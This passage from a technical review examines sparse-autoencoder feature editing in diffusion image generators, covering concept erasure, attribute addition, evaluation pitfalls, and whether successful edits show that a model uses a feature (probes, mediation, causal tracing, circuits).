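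The same $\gamma$ can also produce very different coefficients for different features. If a patch's coefficient equals the feature's average, the new coefficient is $\gamma(\bar s_i^{\,c})^2$. With $\gamma = -5$, that is −1.25 for a feature that averages 0.5 and −20 for one that averages 2. Cywiński and Deja used $\gamma = -1$ for all styles but tuned it for each object, from −1 for flames to −30 for cats. They also edited the pass without the prompt, where changes tend to cancel those in the prompted pass. This may be one reason some objects needed such strong settings.

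It is unclear whether SAeUron keeps the reconstruction error, which is 18% of the variance in one SAE and 20% in the other. Cywiński and Deja say that they keep it, but their pseudocode instead adds back the change in the 20,480 coefficients, which can't be right because an activation has only 1,280 entries. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) describes SAeUron as writing back only the reconstruction, without the error.

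Cywiński and Deja published the method at the ICML conference in 2025. The table below compares the results from their January 2025 preprint, in per cent, with those of the strongest competitor for each task. Both competitors change the model's weights. "Erased" is the share of pictures in which a classifier no longer recognises the unwanted concept. The next two columns show how often classifiers still recognise what should have stayed.

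| Task and method | Erased | Others of the same kind kept | Other kind kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styles, SAeUron | 96.8 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| Styles, ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 91.2 |
| Objects, SAeUron | 84.2 | 90.1 | 76.8 | 83.7 |
| Objects, SalUn | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 94.3 |

SAeUron was the best method for styles and the second best for objects, where it was well behind SalUn. When it erased an object, classifiers recognised the style only 77% of the time, so the edit often damaged more than the object. The "erased" score doesn't measure this damage, because it counts any image without a recognisable trace of the object as a success, even an image of grey fog.

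Xu and colleagues tried the same rule on two fast diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. They trained their SAEs using 500,000 ordinary captions rather than a benchmark's list of styles, and they added the reconstruction error back. They edited one feature for each of ten styles. Among the dictionaries that kept at least 90% of other styles and objects recognisable, the best erased the style in 53.8% of pictures on SANA-Sprint and 44.0% on Nitro-1-PixArt. When they edited a different style's feature instead, the rates were 3.5% and 1.2%. This control, which the SAeUron preprint doesn't include, is good evidence that the erasure depends on the chosen feature rather than general damage to the image. The lower success rates could come from the broader dictionaries, the different generators or the requirement to preserve everything else.

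### Finding the patches without steering them

Cassano and colleagues separately tested how well SAE features locate an object and how well editing those features removes it. They compared four SAEs, two of which use labels in training: their own earlier *SAEmnesia* (2025) and G-SAE, which they adapted from language models. The remaining two were SAeUron's and Surkov and colleagues' SAE for the block up.0.1 of SDXL Turbo. With SAeUron and SAEmnesia, they rescaled features and wrote back the reconstruction. With G-SAE and Surkov and colleagues' SAE, they used the simpler edit along the decoder direction.

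They first generated one picture of each UnlearnCanvas object with and without the edit, and compared the activations at the edited layer. At SAeUron's median strength, 27.6% of the individual values fell outside the range found in the unedited pictures. The activations also became much longer, with some reaching a length of 1,000, compared with around 100 for most unedited ones. The unedited range comes from only 20 pictures, so activations from a new unedited picture would sometimes fall outside it too, and it would have been useful to measure how often. But this seems unlikely to explain a tenfold increase in length.

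One test used Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, to look for visible artefacts. It counted a picture as bad if it contained a large blob that broke with the surrounding style, was mostly one flat colour, or showed a faint silhouette against an empty background. It found artefacts in 2% of Stable Diffusion's unedited pictures and 57% of those edited with SAeUron.

Their alternative uses the same features only as detectors:

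1. At each denoising step, the program marks every patch where one of the concept's features is more active than its average.
2. It extends the marked region by one patch in every direction.
3. It replaces the activation of each marked patch with that of an unmarked patch, chosen at random from the same picture and step.

This method has no strength setting to tune, and each replacement is an activation the model has just produced. The results for objects, in per cent, were as follows.

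| SAE | Values out of range after feature edit | Artefacts, feature edit | Artefacts, patch replacement | Erased, feature edit | Erased, patch replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6 | 57.0 | 16.3 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0 | 49.8 | 15.5 | 94.7 | 91.4 |
| G-SAE | 18.8 | 43.1 | 22.5 | 78.1 | 94.0 |
| SDXL Turbo | 83.7 | 61.0 | 8.0 | 13.9 | 14.4 |

Replacing patches reduced artefacts for all four SAEs. The lost reconstruction error can't be the main cause of the artefacts, because the simpler edit, used with two SAEs, never wrote back a reconstruction and still spoiled 43% and 61% of the pictures. Excessive strength is a likelier cause, but a weaker edit may not remove the object. In Cassano and colleagues' example pictures of horses, strong edits left severe artefacts and weak ones left the horse. They would need to plot artefacts against erasure at every strength,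 for every object, to show how general this trade-off is.

The SDXL Turbo result is weaker than its 8% suggests, because the classifier still recognised the object in about 86% of the pictures. The choice of block may explain this, since edits to objects in RIEBench relied mostly on up.0.0, while up.0.1 supplied colour, material and style.

People found an even larger difference in artefacts between feature editing and patch replacement than Qwen2-VL did, though the human studies tested only one SAE, SAEmnesia. Eighteen annotators judged a subset of 150 pictures. By majority vote, they found artefacts in none of the unedited pictures, 90.7% of those with edited features and 10.0% of those with replaced patches. Qwen2-VL's figures for the same subset were 10.0%, 39.5% and 14.0%, so it missed more than half of the feature-edited pictures in which people found artefacts. In a second study, 26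 people compared the two methods on 47 pairs of pictures, giving 1,183 judgements. They preferred patch replacement in 74.8% of these, preferred the feature edit in 3.6% and called both pictures bad in 19.5%.

The benefit varied a lot between objects. With SAeUron's features, patch replacement cut the artefact rate from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds and from 74.5% to 5.9% for bears. The rate only fell from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and it stayed at 31.4% for humans. Cassano and colleagues attribute this sort of variation to how well the features detect each object. The artefact rates without patch replacement also don't follow $\gamma$ closely. Cywiński and Deja set $\gamma$ to −5 for birds and −15 for dogs, yet the edited birds had artefacts much more often. One might expect this if the same $\gamma$ means different strengths for different features.

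Patch replacement erased slightly fewer objects than feature editing for two of the SAEs, by 1.8 points for SAeUron (well within the reported uncertainty of about 6 points) and 3.3 points for SAEmnesia. With SAeUron's features, classifiers recognised the style more often after patch replacement than after feature editing (86.6% against 74.1%), but recognised other objects less often (81.1% against 85.6%).

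The features also don't mark an object completely. Without the extra border of one patch, replacement with SAeUron's features erased only 49.1% of objects, so the patches just outside the detected region must often contain enough information for the model to still draw the object. In a separate test with SAEmnesia, copying the nearest unmarked patch erased fewer objects than copying a random one (59.5% against 77.8%), perhaps because the nearest patch is the most likely to contain some of the object.

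Patch replacement probably has an advantage because something has to fill the space where a removed horse was. A copied patch supplies some grass or sky, while subtracting a "horse" direction doesn't specify what should go there. The RIEBench results fit this explanation, since deleting objects was the only kind of edit where SAE features did not beat the alternatives.

Cassano and colleagues say that patch replacement keeps the activations in distribution. They compared the values in the copied patches with those in all patches and found similar distributions. But this comparison treats each patch separately. The activations in SDXL Turbo also encode a patch's position, and if those in Stable Diffusion do too, a patch copied from the top left corner to the centre brings the wrong position with it. The whole grid can therefore be unlike anything the model normally produces, even if every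 patch in it is ordinary. This may partly explain the remaining artefacts.

### Adding a feature chosen by text

Adding an attribute may be easier than removing an object, since the object stays where it is. Xu and colleagues tested this with changes such as making a green dress red, a wooden chair metal, or a closed umbrella open. For editing, they used 15 of their 150 SAEs, taken from a middle layer of each model. They also applied the SANA-Sprint dictionaries to SANA, the slower model that SANA-Sprint is derived from.

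For each edit, the program picks one feature with their text search over activating patches and adds its decoder direction inside the outline of the object:

$$h'_{t,p} = h_{t,p} + M_p\,\rho\,R(t)\,\hat u$$

Here $M_p$ is 1 for patches inside the outline and 0 elsewhere, $\hat u$ is the direction scaled to length 1, and $R(t)$ is the typical length of an activation at denoising step $t$. The strength $\rho$ is a fraction of that length, so at $\rho = 0.1$ the edit adds a vector a tenth as long as a typical activation.

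The benchmark has 1,000 cases, with each target concept in ten contexts. In half of the contexts, the original prompt doesn't specify the attribute, and in the other half it specifies a competing one, such as a closed rosebud when the target is a rose in full bloom. The gain is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the target description and a crop around the object. A second score is the LPIPS distance outside the object, where nothing should change.

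The reference direction is the average activation of the object region in a picture made from a new prompt, minus the average in the original picture. It is dense, meaning it can contain everything that distinguishes the two regions. The table gives the gain for each method, with the change outside the object in brackets. The single-feature row gives results for the best dictionary for each model.

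| Method | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | 0.038 (0.393) | 0.036 (0.290) | 0.039 (0.421) |
| Dense direction | 0.039 (0.147) | 0.029 (0.060) | 0.035 (0.219) |
| Single feature | 0.033 (0.166) | 0.023 (0.054) | 0.030 (0.242) |

The single feature achieved 86%, 78% and 86% of the dense direction's gain. Averaged over all 15 dictionaries, the figures were 79%, 69% and 82%. The single feature also changed the rest of the picture far less than a new prompt did. Changing colours and textures was easier than changing state or shape, for example by opening the umbrella.

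These gains are higher than a user with a fixed strength could expect. For each case and random seed, Xu and colleagues generated pictures at ten strengths, from $\rho = 0.05$ to 1.5, and reported the one with the highest gain. They disclose this, but it matters because scores vary partly by chance. Suppose a direction had no real effect on the dress, and its ten edits shifted the score up or down at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the ten shifts would average about 0.015, nearly half of the best gain in the table. Real edits at neighbouring strengths resemble each other, so the effect of the selection is probably smaller.

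The dense direction also got the best of ten strengths, so comparing its gain with the feature's is fairer than looking at the absolute gains. But the feature's gain as a percentage of the dense direction's can still be too high. If the true gains were 0.020 for the feature and 0.030 for the dense direction, the percentage would be 67%. If lucky selection added 0.008 to both, it would rise to 74%. Testing a random direction at ten strengths would show how much of the gain comes from selection, but the benchmark doesn't include this test. Choosing the strength by the target score also ignores damage elsewhere in the image. For one feature in the paper, doubling $\rho$ from 0.15 to 0.30 brought no further gain but nearly doubled the change outside the object.

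### Good reconstruction and poor dictionaries

The quality of an SAE's reconstructions was a poor guide to whether its features would be useful for editing. One of Xu and colleagues' SAEs scored 0.9997 on explained variance with few features in use, which may be partly because of how they calculate it. They pool all entries of all activations, so differences between entries count as variance even if those differences are the same at every patch.

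Suppose activations have two entries, the first always close to 100 and the second always close to 0, and each varies between patches with a variance of 1. The pooled variance is about 2,501, of which 2,500 comes from the fixed difference. An SAE could reproduce this difference with its constant $b$ alone. With no working features at all, it would have an explained variance of

$$1 - \frac{1}{2501} \approx 0.9996.$$

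All the information about the picture would be in the small part that the dictionary missed. Real activations are less extreme, and the SAE did have some working features, but a score near 1 doesn't necessarily mean that a dictionary has captured much.

Starting the constant at the average activation, which brought more features into use, also made more features available to the text search. For the two SAE designs that don't use TopK, this kind of starting point made 1.8 to 4.4 times as many features searchable and improved the average gain in 22 of 24 comparisons. TopK dictionaries already had more than 12,000 searchable features without it, and adding more didn't consistently help.

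Researchers who want to use an SAE for editing have to test it by editing images, because explained variance and the number of searchable features are not enough to show how well it will work. On one layer of Nitro-1-PixArt, a TopK SAE explained 97.3% of the variance and had 18,189 searchable features, while an SAE trained with the older sparsity penalty explained 92.7% and had 6,983. The second SAE still had the larger average gain, 0.0217 compared with 0.0185.

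### Features that respond and features that produce

The patches that activate a feature show what it responds to, but adding the feature may produce something else or have little effect. According to Xu and colleagues, *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separates language-model features that activate in response to a concept from features that make the model produce it, and shows that choosing features by their effect on the output can improve steering.

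An image generator might have one feature that is active wherever the ground is in shadow and another that makes later layers darken the ground. A search through activating patches would favour the first, but a user who wants to add a shadow needs the second. The two may be the same feature, but the patches don't show whether they are. Xu and colleagues also suggest that the difference between what activates a feature and what it does could explain why better matches to the text didn't reliably make edits more local, since an edit's side effects depend on what the decoder direction adds.

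Their style tests contain some possible examples. For each style, they chose the feature whose activity was most specific to it. In the best SANA-Sprint dictionary, suppressing the "Mosaic" feature erased the style in every picture, but suppressing the "Neon Lines" feature erased that style in only 2.5%. In the best Nitro-1-PixArt dictionary, suppression erased "Mosaic" in 32.5% of pictures and "Neon Lines" in 90%. It erased "Red Blue Ink" in only 5% of pictures with SANA-Sprint and in none with Nitro-1-PixArt. Where suppression rarely erased a style, the feature may respond to the style without helping to produce it, or it may help while other features produce enough of the style without it.

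Researchers could add each feature while generating images from a few neutral prompts, score the images, and select features by their effect. One of the SANA-Sprint dictionaries has 15,754 searchable features. Testing them all is manageable for a model that needs one denoising step but slow for one that needs 50. To save compute, researchers could shortlist perhaps twenty features by the image patches that activate them and test only those. The best-scoring feature would then need a second test on new prompts, because picking the best of twenty features inflates the score in the same way as picking the best of ten strengths.

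## Does a successful change show that the model uses the feature?

Suppose a researcher has found a direction for depth and it has passed every test so far. Activations along it rise with distance, and adding it at the barn makes the barn look farther away, even with new prompts. It is tempting to conclude that the generator uses this direction whenever it draws something far away. The argument runs like this:

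1. When the model runs undisturbed, the direction tracks depth.
2. When someone adds the direction to the activations, the depth in the picture changes.
3. Therefore, the undisturbed model produces depth by way of this direction.

A probe can show that some activations correlate with a feature, and an edit can show that changing them changes the image. Both can be true even if the model doesn't use those activations to produce the feature in an unedited run.

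### Depth and blur

Suppose each activation has only two entries, $(a, b)$, where $a$ is the depth of a patch and $b$ is how blurred it will look. In all the pictures used to train the probe, things get blurrier with distance, so $a = b$. The next layer uses $b$ but not $a$.

Any two weights that add up to 1 give a perfect depth probe on these pictures. Training usually favours small weights, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is (0.5, 0.5). The smallest edit that raises this probe's reading at a patch from 3 to 5 adds 2 to both entries.

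| Activation | Probe reads | Next layer reads |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), unedited | 3 | 3 |
| (5, 5), edited along the probe | 5 | 5 |
| (5, 3), only depth changed | 4 | 3 |
| (3, 5), only blur changed | 4 | 5 |

The edit along the probe makes the patch blurrier. A depth estimator that treats blur as a sign of distance will estimate that the patch is farther away, and a person may see it that way too. But the full effect comes from changing $b$. Changing $a$ alone does nothing to the picture, so the model encodes depth in $a$ without using it.

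The activations (5, 3) and (3, 5) are out-of-distribution, at least for pictures like these, but the more natural edit, (5, 5), can't distinguish between the two explanations. It would help to collect unedited pictures in which depth and blur vary separately, such as landscapes that are sharp to the horizon. A probe trained on those as well would need a weight of zero on $b$.

As Chen and colleagues increased the depth of added objects, some of the objects became blurrier. The model may represent distance and blur distant things as a camera would. Or the edit may have changed the blur directly, which made the objects look more distant. The example pictures fit both explanations.

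### Sufficiency, necessity and mediation

A direction is sufficient for a property if adding it produces the property. Researchers test this by adding the direction where the property is missing, for example to make a green dress red. Success shows that later layers can turn this input into red, but they might normally produce red from a different input. Similarly, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that restoring a suppressed concept with features from the unedited model shows that the edited model responds to those features, but doesn't show that the concept had remained in it.

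A direction is necessary if removing it prevents the property. The test is to remove it where the model would normally draw the property, for instance by setting the feature's coefficient to zero. As with the erasure scores, general damage can be mistaken for a successful removal. Roy (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models*, switched off parts of a small face generator and measured performance losses of 26% to 128%, but such losses don't show what the parts did. Conversely, the property may survive because the model has a backup pathway, even if it normally relies on the removed direction.

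Mediation is closest to what "used" means here. If adding "red" to the prompt makes the dress red, a feature mediates that effect to the extent that the effect passes through it. Let $Y(x, m)$ be the redness of the dress when the prompt is $x$ and the feature has the values $m$. The researcher runs the prompt with and without "red" and records the feature's values in both runs. Then they run the plain prompt again, with the feature set to its values from the red run:

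$$\text{total effect} = Y(\text{red}, m_{\text{red}}) - Y(\text{plain}, m_{\text{plain}})$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(\text{plain}, m_{\text{red}}) - Y(\text{plain}, m_{\text{plain}})$$

If redness is 0.9 with the red prompt, 0.1 with the plain one and 0.7 after the swap, the total effect is 0.8 and the indirect effect is 0.6, so by this measure three quarters of the word's effect can pass through the feature. The researcher should also do the reverse swap, putting the plain values into the red run. If the dress stays fully red, the feature can carry the colour, but the model also has another way to produce it.

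The two swaps give different results whenever features combine non-additively. Suppose a dress turns red if either of two features is active, and the red prompt activates both. Adding one of them to the plain run turns the dress red, but removing it from the red run leaves the dress red. If both features must be active, the results are reversed.

With images, the two runs may place the woman differently, so values copied from a patch on the dress in one run could land on the pavement in the other. The method also assumes that the prompt causes the property. But the distance to the street in "a woman in a dress" depends largely on the starting noise, so to study it a researcher would have to compare runs with different noise, whose layouts may have little in common.

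### Routes that the edit opens

An edit can also produce a property through a mechanism that is inactive in normal runs. Suppose $a$ is again depth, which the next layer ignores, and the second entry is now $d$, which is zero in every normal run. The next layer would draw haze if $d$ were above zero. The direction (1, 1) tracks depth perfectly in normal runs, because $d$ is zero and so $a + d = a$. Adding this direction raises $d$ above zero, which produces haze and makes the scene look deeper. But the model normally uses neither entry, because the next layer ignores $a$ and $d$ never varies.

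Taking values from a real run does not always prevent this. Say that the current activation is (3, 0) and the one from a deeper scene is (5, 0). Swapping only the component along (1, 1) gives

$$(3,0) + \frac{(2,0)\cdot(1,1)}{(1,1)\cdot(1,1)}\,(1,1) = (4,1),$$

so the haze appears although both activations were normal. Copying the whole activation would give (5, 0) and no haze.

Training an ordinary probe does not favour giving $d$ any weight, but searching for directions that change the picture does. In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with generators of faces, churches and animals. They first trained an SAE, then fitted a linear map from its coefficients to an edit, using a loss that falls as the picture better matches a description such as "smiling". They call the resulting edits a causal probe and say they are meant to verify meaning, not to edit images. But training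 selected the direction for its effect, as with the h-space directions of Kwon and colleagues, so a smile in the edited picture shows only that the training worked.

The edits by Chen and colleagues carry a milder version of this risk because they use the Adam optimiser. If the probe had accidentally learned a weight of 0.01 for $d$, Adam would at first change $d$ about as much as $a$.

### Tracing a word through Stable Diffusion

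The first well-known attempt to measure mediation in a text-to-image model was by Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They adapted causal tracing, a method from work on language models, where it is also known as activation patching or interchange intervention. It compares three runs:

1. The clean run uses an ordinary prompt, such as one that asks for an object in the style of Van Gogh.
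2. The corrupted run uses the same prompt, but with random noise added to the vector for "Van Gogh", so the style disappears.
3. The restored run is like the corrupted run, except that the program copies one layer's activations from the clean run at every denoising step.

If the style comes back, the layer counts as causal. Basu and colleagues measured the recovery by the CLIP similarity between the restored picture and the original caption. They set the cut-off by having people judge pictures for ten prompts per attribute. They tested objects, styles, colours and actions, with 560 captions each for style and colour. They left out viewpoint and number because the unedited model too often got these wrong.

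The researchers divided the U-Net into 70 layers and found that many could restore an attribute, though which layers did so depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer restored style but not objects, colours or actions. Most cross-attention layers were not causal, which surprised the researchers because these layers read the prompt, although one in the middle of the network restored actions. In the text encoder, by contrast, only the first self-attention layer, at the last word of the subject, restored the picture, and this held for all four attributes.

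Basu and colleagues then used the result to change the model permanently. Rewriting a weight matrix in that one text-encoder layer removed styles and objects, while the same procedure in the encoder's other self-attention layers had no useful effect. This supports the tracing result well, because they chose the layer before making the edit.

The U-Net result is harder to interpret. A layer's activations at every step contain much more than the style, including the layout of the clean picture as it takes shape, so restoring them may copy most of a finished picture into the corrupted run. Causal layers were most common in the second half of the U-Net, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Basu and colleagues also found that some layers could nearly restore the original picture when the whole prompt was corrupted, so one layer can be enough to supply almost everything the prompt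 would have. The experiment doesn't test whether the model needs that layer, and it doesn't test any single feature.

The finding about the text encoder does not hold for all models. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) repeated the tracing on other generators and found one causal state only in those with a single CLIP encoder. Stable Diffusion XL, which combines two encoders, and DeepFloyd, which uses T5, had no such state. In Stable Diffusion XL's U-Net, only about 5% of the layers were causal.

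### Circuits in diffusion transformers

More recently, *DifFRACT* traced how individual features affect one another in the fast version of FLUX.1, using transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of one of the model's small per-patch networks from that network's input, so its features describe a computation rather than a stored activation. *DifFRACT* trained 32 transcoders, one for the image stream and one for the text stream in each of the first 16 blocks.

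For a given prompt and denoising step, they hold the attention weights and a few other quantities fixed at the values from the normal run. The score of a later feature is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, the transcoders' errors and the inputs, plus a constant. An earlier feature contributes

$$A_i = s_i\,(g\cdot f_i),$$

where $s_i$ is its coefficient, $f_i$ its decoder direction, and $g$ the rate at which the later feature's score changes with the activation at that point. With a coefficient of 2 and $g\cdot f_i = 0.3$, the earlier feature adds 0.6 to the score. A map of these contributions is called a circuit. It describes a normal run, which an edit can't do, and the researchers then tested their circuits with edits.

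When prompted for "a white stop sign", FLUX.1 tends to draw a red one. In the circuit for a feature that responds to red areas of the image, features on the words "stop sign" raise the score and those for "white" lower it. Suppressing only the image feature produced the requested colour in fewer than half of the pictures. Suppressing it along with three text features for typically red things worked in 26 to 30 of 30 pictures for this prompt and two similar ones. This result would be expected if the model had a backup pathway. A researcher who had tested only the image feature might have concluded that it mattered little.

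But an edit guided by a circuit can succeed even if the circuit is wrong. The researchers compared several ways of choosing the three extra features, using eight prompts with 30 pictures each. A person labelled the pictures without knowing which edit had produced them.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| The image feature for red | 56.2% | 0.0% |
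| With three chosen for being active alongside it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| With three chosen from the circuit | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The 5.4-point difference between the last two rows is not statistically significant. Choosing features by correlation therefore corrected the colour about as well as tracing the computation did, although the circuit's features did less damage. For "a blue strawberry on a white plate", even the circuit's features destroyed the strawberry in all 30 pictures.

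Another test involved a text feature that is active on "dog" and inhibits the features for cats. According to the circuit, inverting this feature alone should not turn a dog into a cat, because other features still promote a dog, and it didn't in any of 36 pictures. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog in 29 of 36 pictures but produced only one cat. Making both changes produced a cat in 36% of pictures. The researchers point out that the joint edit also used different strengths, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inverted feature.

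The timing of edits also mattered. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two of four steps removed the cat in 72% of pictures, but suppressing them in the last two never did. This is consistent with the circuits, in which text sources had supplied an average of 90% of the total contribution at the first step and 5% at the last.

These experiments come closer than most steering studies to showing that the model uses a feature, but they have important limits. The edits multiply a feature's coefficient by a negative number (−30 for the cat and −80 for the colour tests), so like SAeUron's edits they push the activation far in the opposite direction. Setting the multiplier to zero would test more cleanly whether the feature is necessary. A circuit also explains the score of one feature, not the generated image. In circuits for image features, earlier features account for only 46%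 of the score on average and error terms for 30%. The circuits leave out the last 41 of the network's 57 blocks, and because they hold the attention weights fixed, they can't explain why a patch attends to a particular word.

### What a claim of use needs

Five controls would rule out most of the alternatives described above.

- **An equally large edit in another direction.** A random direction is the minimum, but it is an easy one to beat, because it will barely overlap with most of the directions that later layers read. The direction of an unrelated feature is stricter. *DifFRACT* includes a version of this for a feature that responds to reflections. Suppressing two minor features from the same layer left all 85 pictures unchanged. They had the same multiplier, but a weakly active feature gets a smaller push from it, so the edits may not have been equally large.
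- **Correlated properties held fixed.** For depth, this means comparing scenes at different distances with the same blur, and scenes with different blur at the same distance.
- **Values from real generations.** These limit out-of-distribution activations, and copying a whole activation also avoids most of the trouble with swapping a single component.
- **Several strengths.** A slightly stronger edit should produce slightly more of the same property. If nothing happens until the picture suddenly falls apart, the edit has probably damaged the computation. For ten prompts with the ambiguous word "bat", the *DifFRACT* researchers strengthened features related to baseball. The baseball meaning appeared in 33% of pictures when they multiplied the features by 30, and in 70% when they multiplied them by 100.
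- **Effects on other properties.** These show whether the edit changed what it was supposed to or simply changed a lot.

An average can easily hide an edit's unintended effects. He and colleagues divide the change in the intended attribute by the average change in the others. Suppose an edit changes smiling by 2 and apparent age by 2, and leaves 19 other attributes alone. The average change in the others is 0.1, so the ratio is 20, which looks excellent even though the edit changes age as much as smiling. The measure also ignores the direction of change, so a frown counts as much as a smile.

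The table shows which of these controls the main studies used. It has no column for correlated properties because none appears to have held one fixed, although the paired prompts used by Surkov and colleagues partly do this.

| Study | Edit compared with | Values from real generations | Strengths | Other effects scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | No edit | No | Increasing depth, in a few examples | No |
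| Surkov and colleagues | Neurons and plain steering | Yes, from a paired run | Several | Change in the whole picture |
| Tinaz and colleagues | The same kind of edit at other stages | No | Chosen for each stage | Change in the whole picture |
| Cywiński and Deja | Other erasure methods | No | Tuned for each object | Other styles and objects |
| Cassano and colleagues | Patch replacement | Yes, for patch replacement | Varied in example pictures | Artefacts, other styles and objects |
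| Xu and colleagues | An unrelated style feature, a dense direction | Only for the dense direction | Ten when adding features | Change outside the object, other styles |
| Basu and colleagues | The same edit at other layers | Yes, whole layers | One | No |
| *DifFRACT* | Other features and steps | No | Mostly one or two | Damage to the object or its surroundings |

No study has a good entry in every column. Surkov and colleagues come close, but they designed their experiment to compare ways of moving visual content between pictures, so it doesn't show how much of a word's effect passes through any one feature.

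### How much does a successful edit prove?

Chen and colleagues accept that a good probe doesn't imply a causal relation, but they take their edits to confirm that depth and object position play a causal role. Surkov and colleagues likewise say that their features causally influence generation. There is a good argument for this view. The edit leaves the model's later layers unchanged, so if moving a mask in the activations moves the object to roughly the intended place, those layers must respond to position in an organised way. Training probably wouldn't have produced such a response to something that never varied in normal runs. An edit that worked by an accidental route might add haze to the image, but it would be unlikely to put a motorbike where the researcher wanted it.

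Others want evidence about what the model computes when it is left unaltered. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), a paper on language models, prefers circuits because other methods "may capture features unused by the model". The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) treats activation patching as a main way to find the activations that matter, but also cites work that questions how reliably such methods locate where a behaviour arises in a model. Circuits therefore need testing too, as the colour experiment in *DifFRACT* shows.

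Part of the disagreement is about what "causal role" means. One reasonable meaning is that later layers respond to the altered activations, and the edits are strong evidence that they do. The edits leave open whether the unedited model depends on the property the probe was trained to read, and the answer may vary between properties. The evidence that the model uses an object's position is fairly good, since few other properties could explain why an object reappears in a chosen place. The evidence for depth is weaker, because blur, haze, size and height in the frame all tend to change with distance, and later layers could be responding to any of them.
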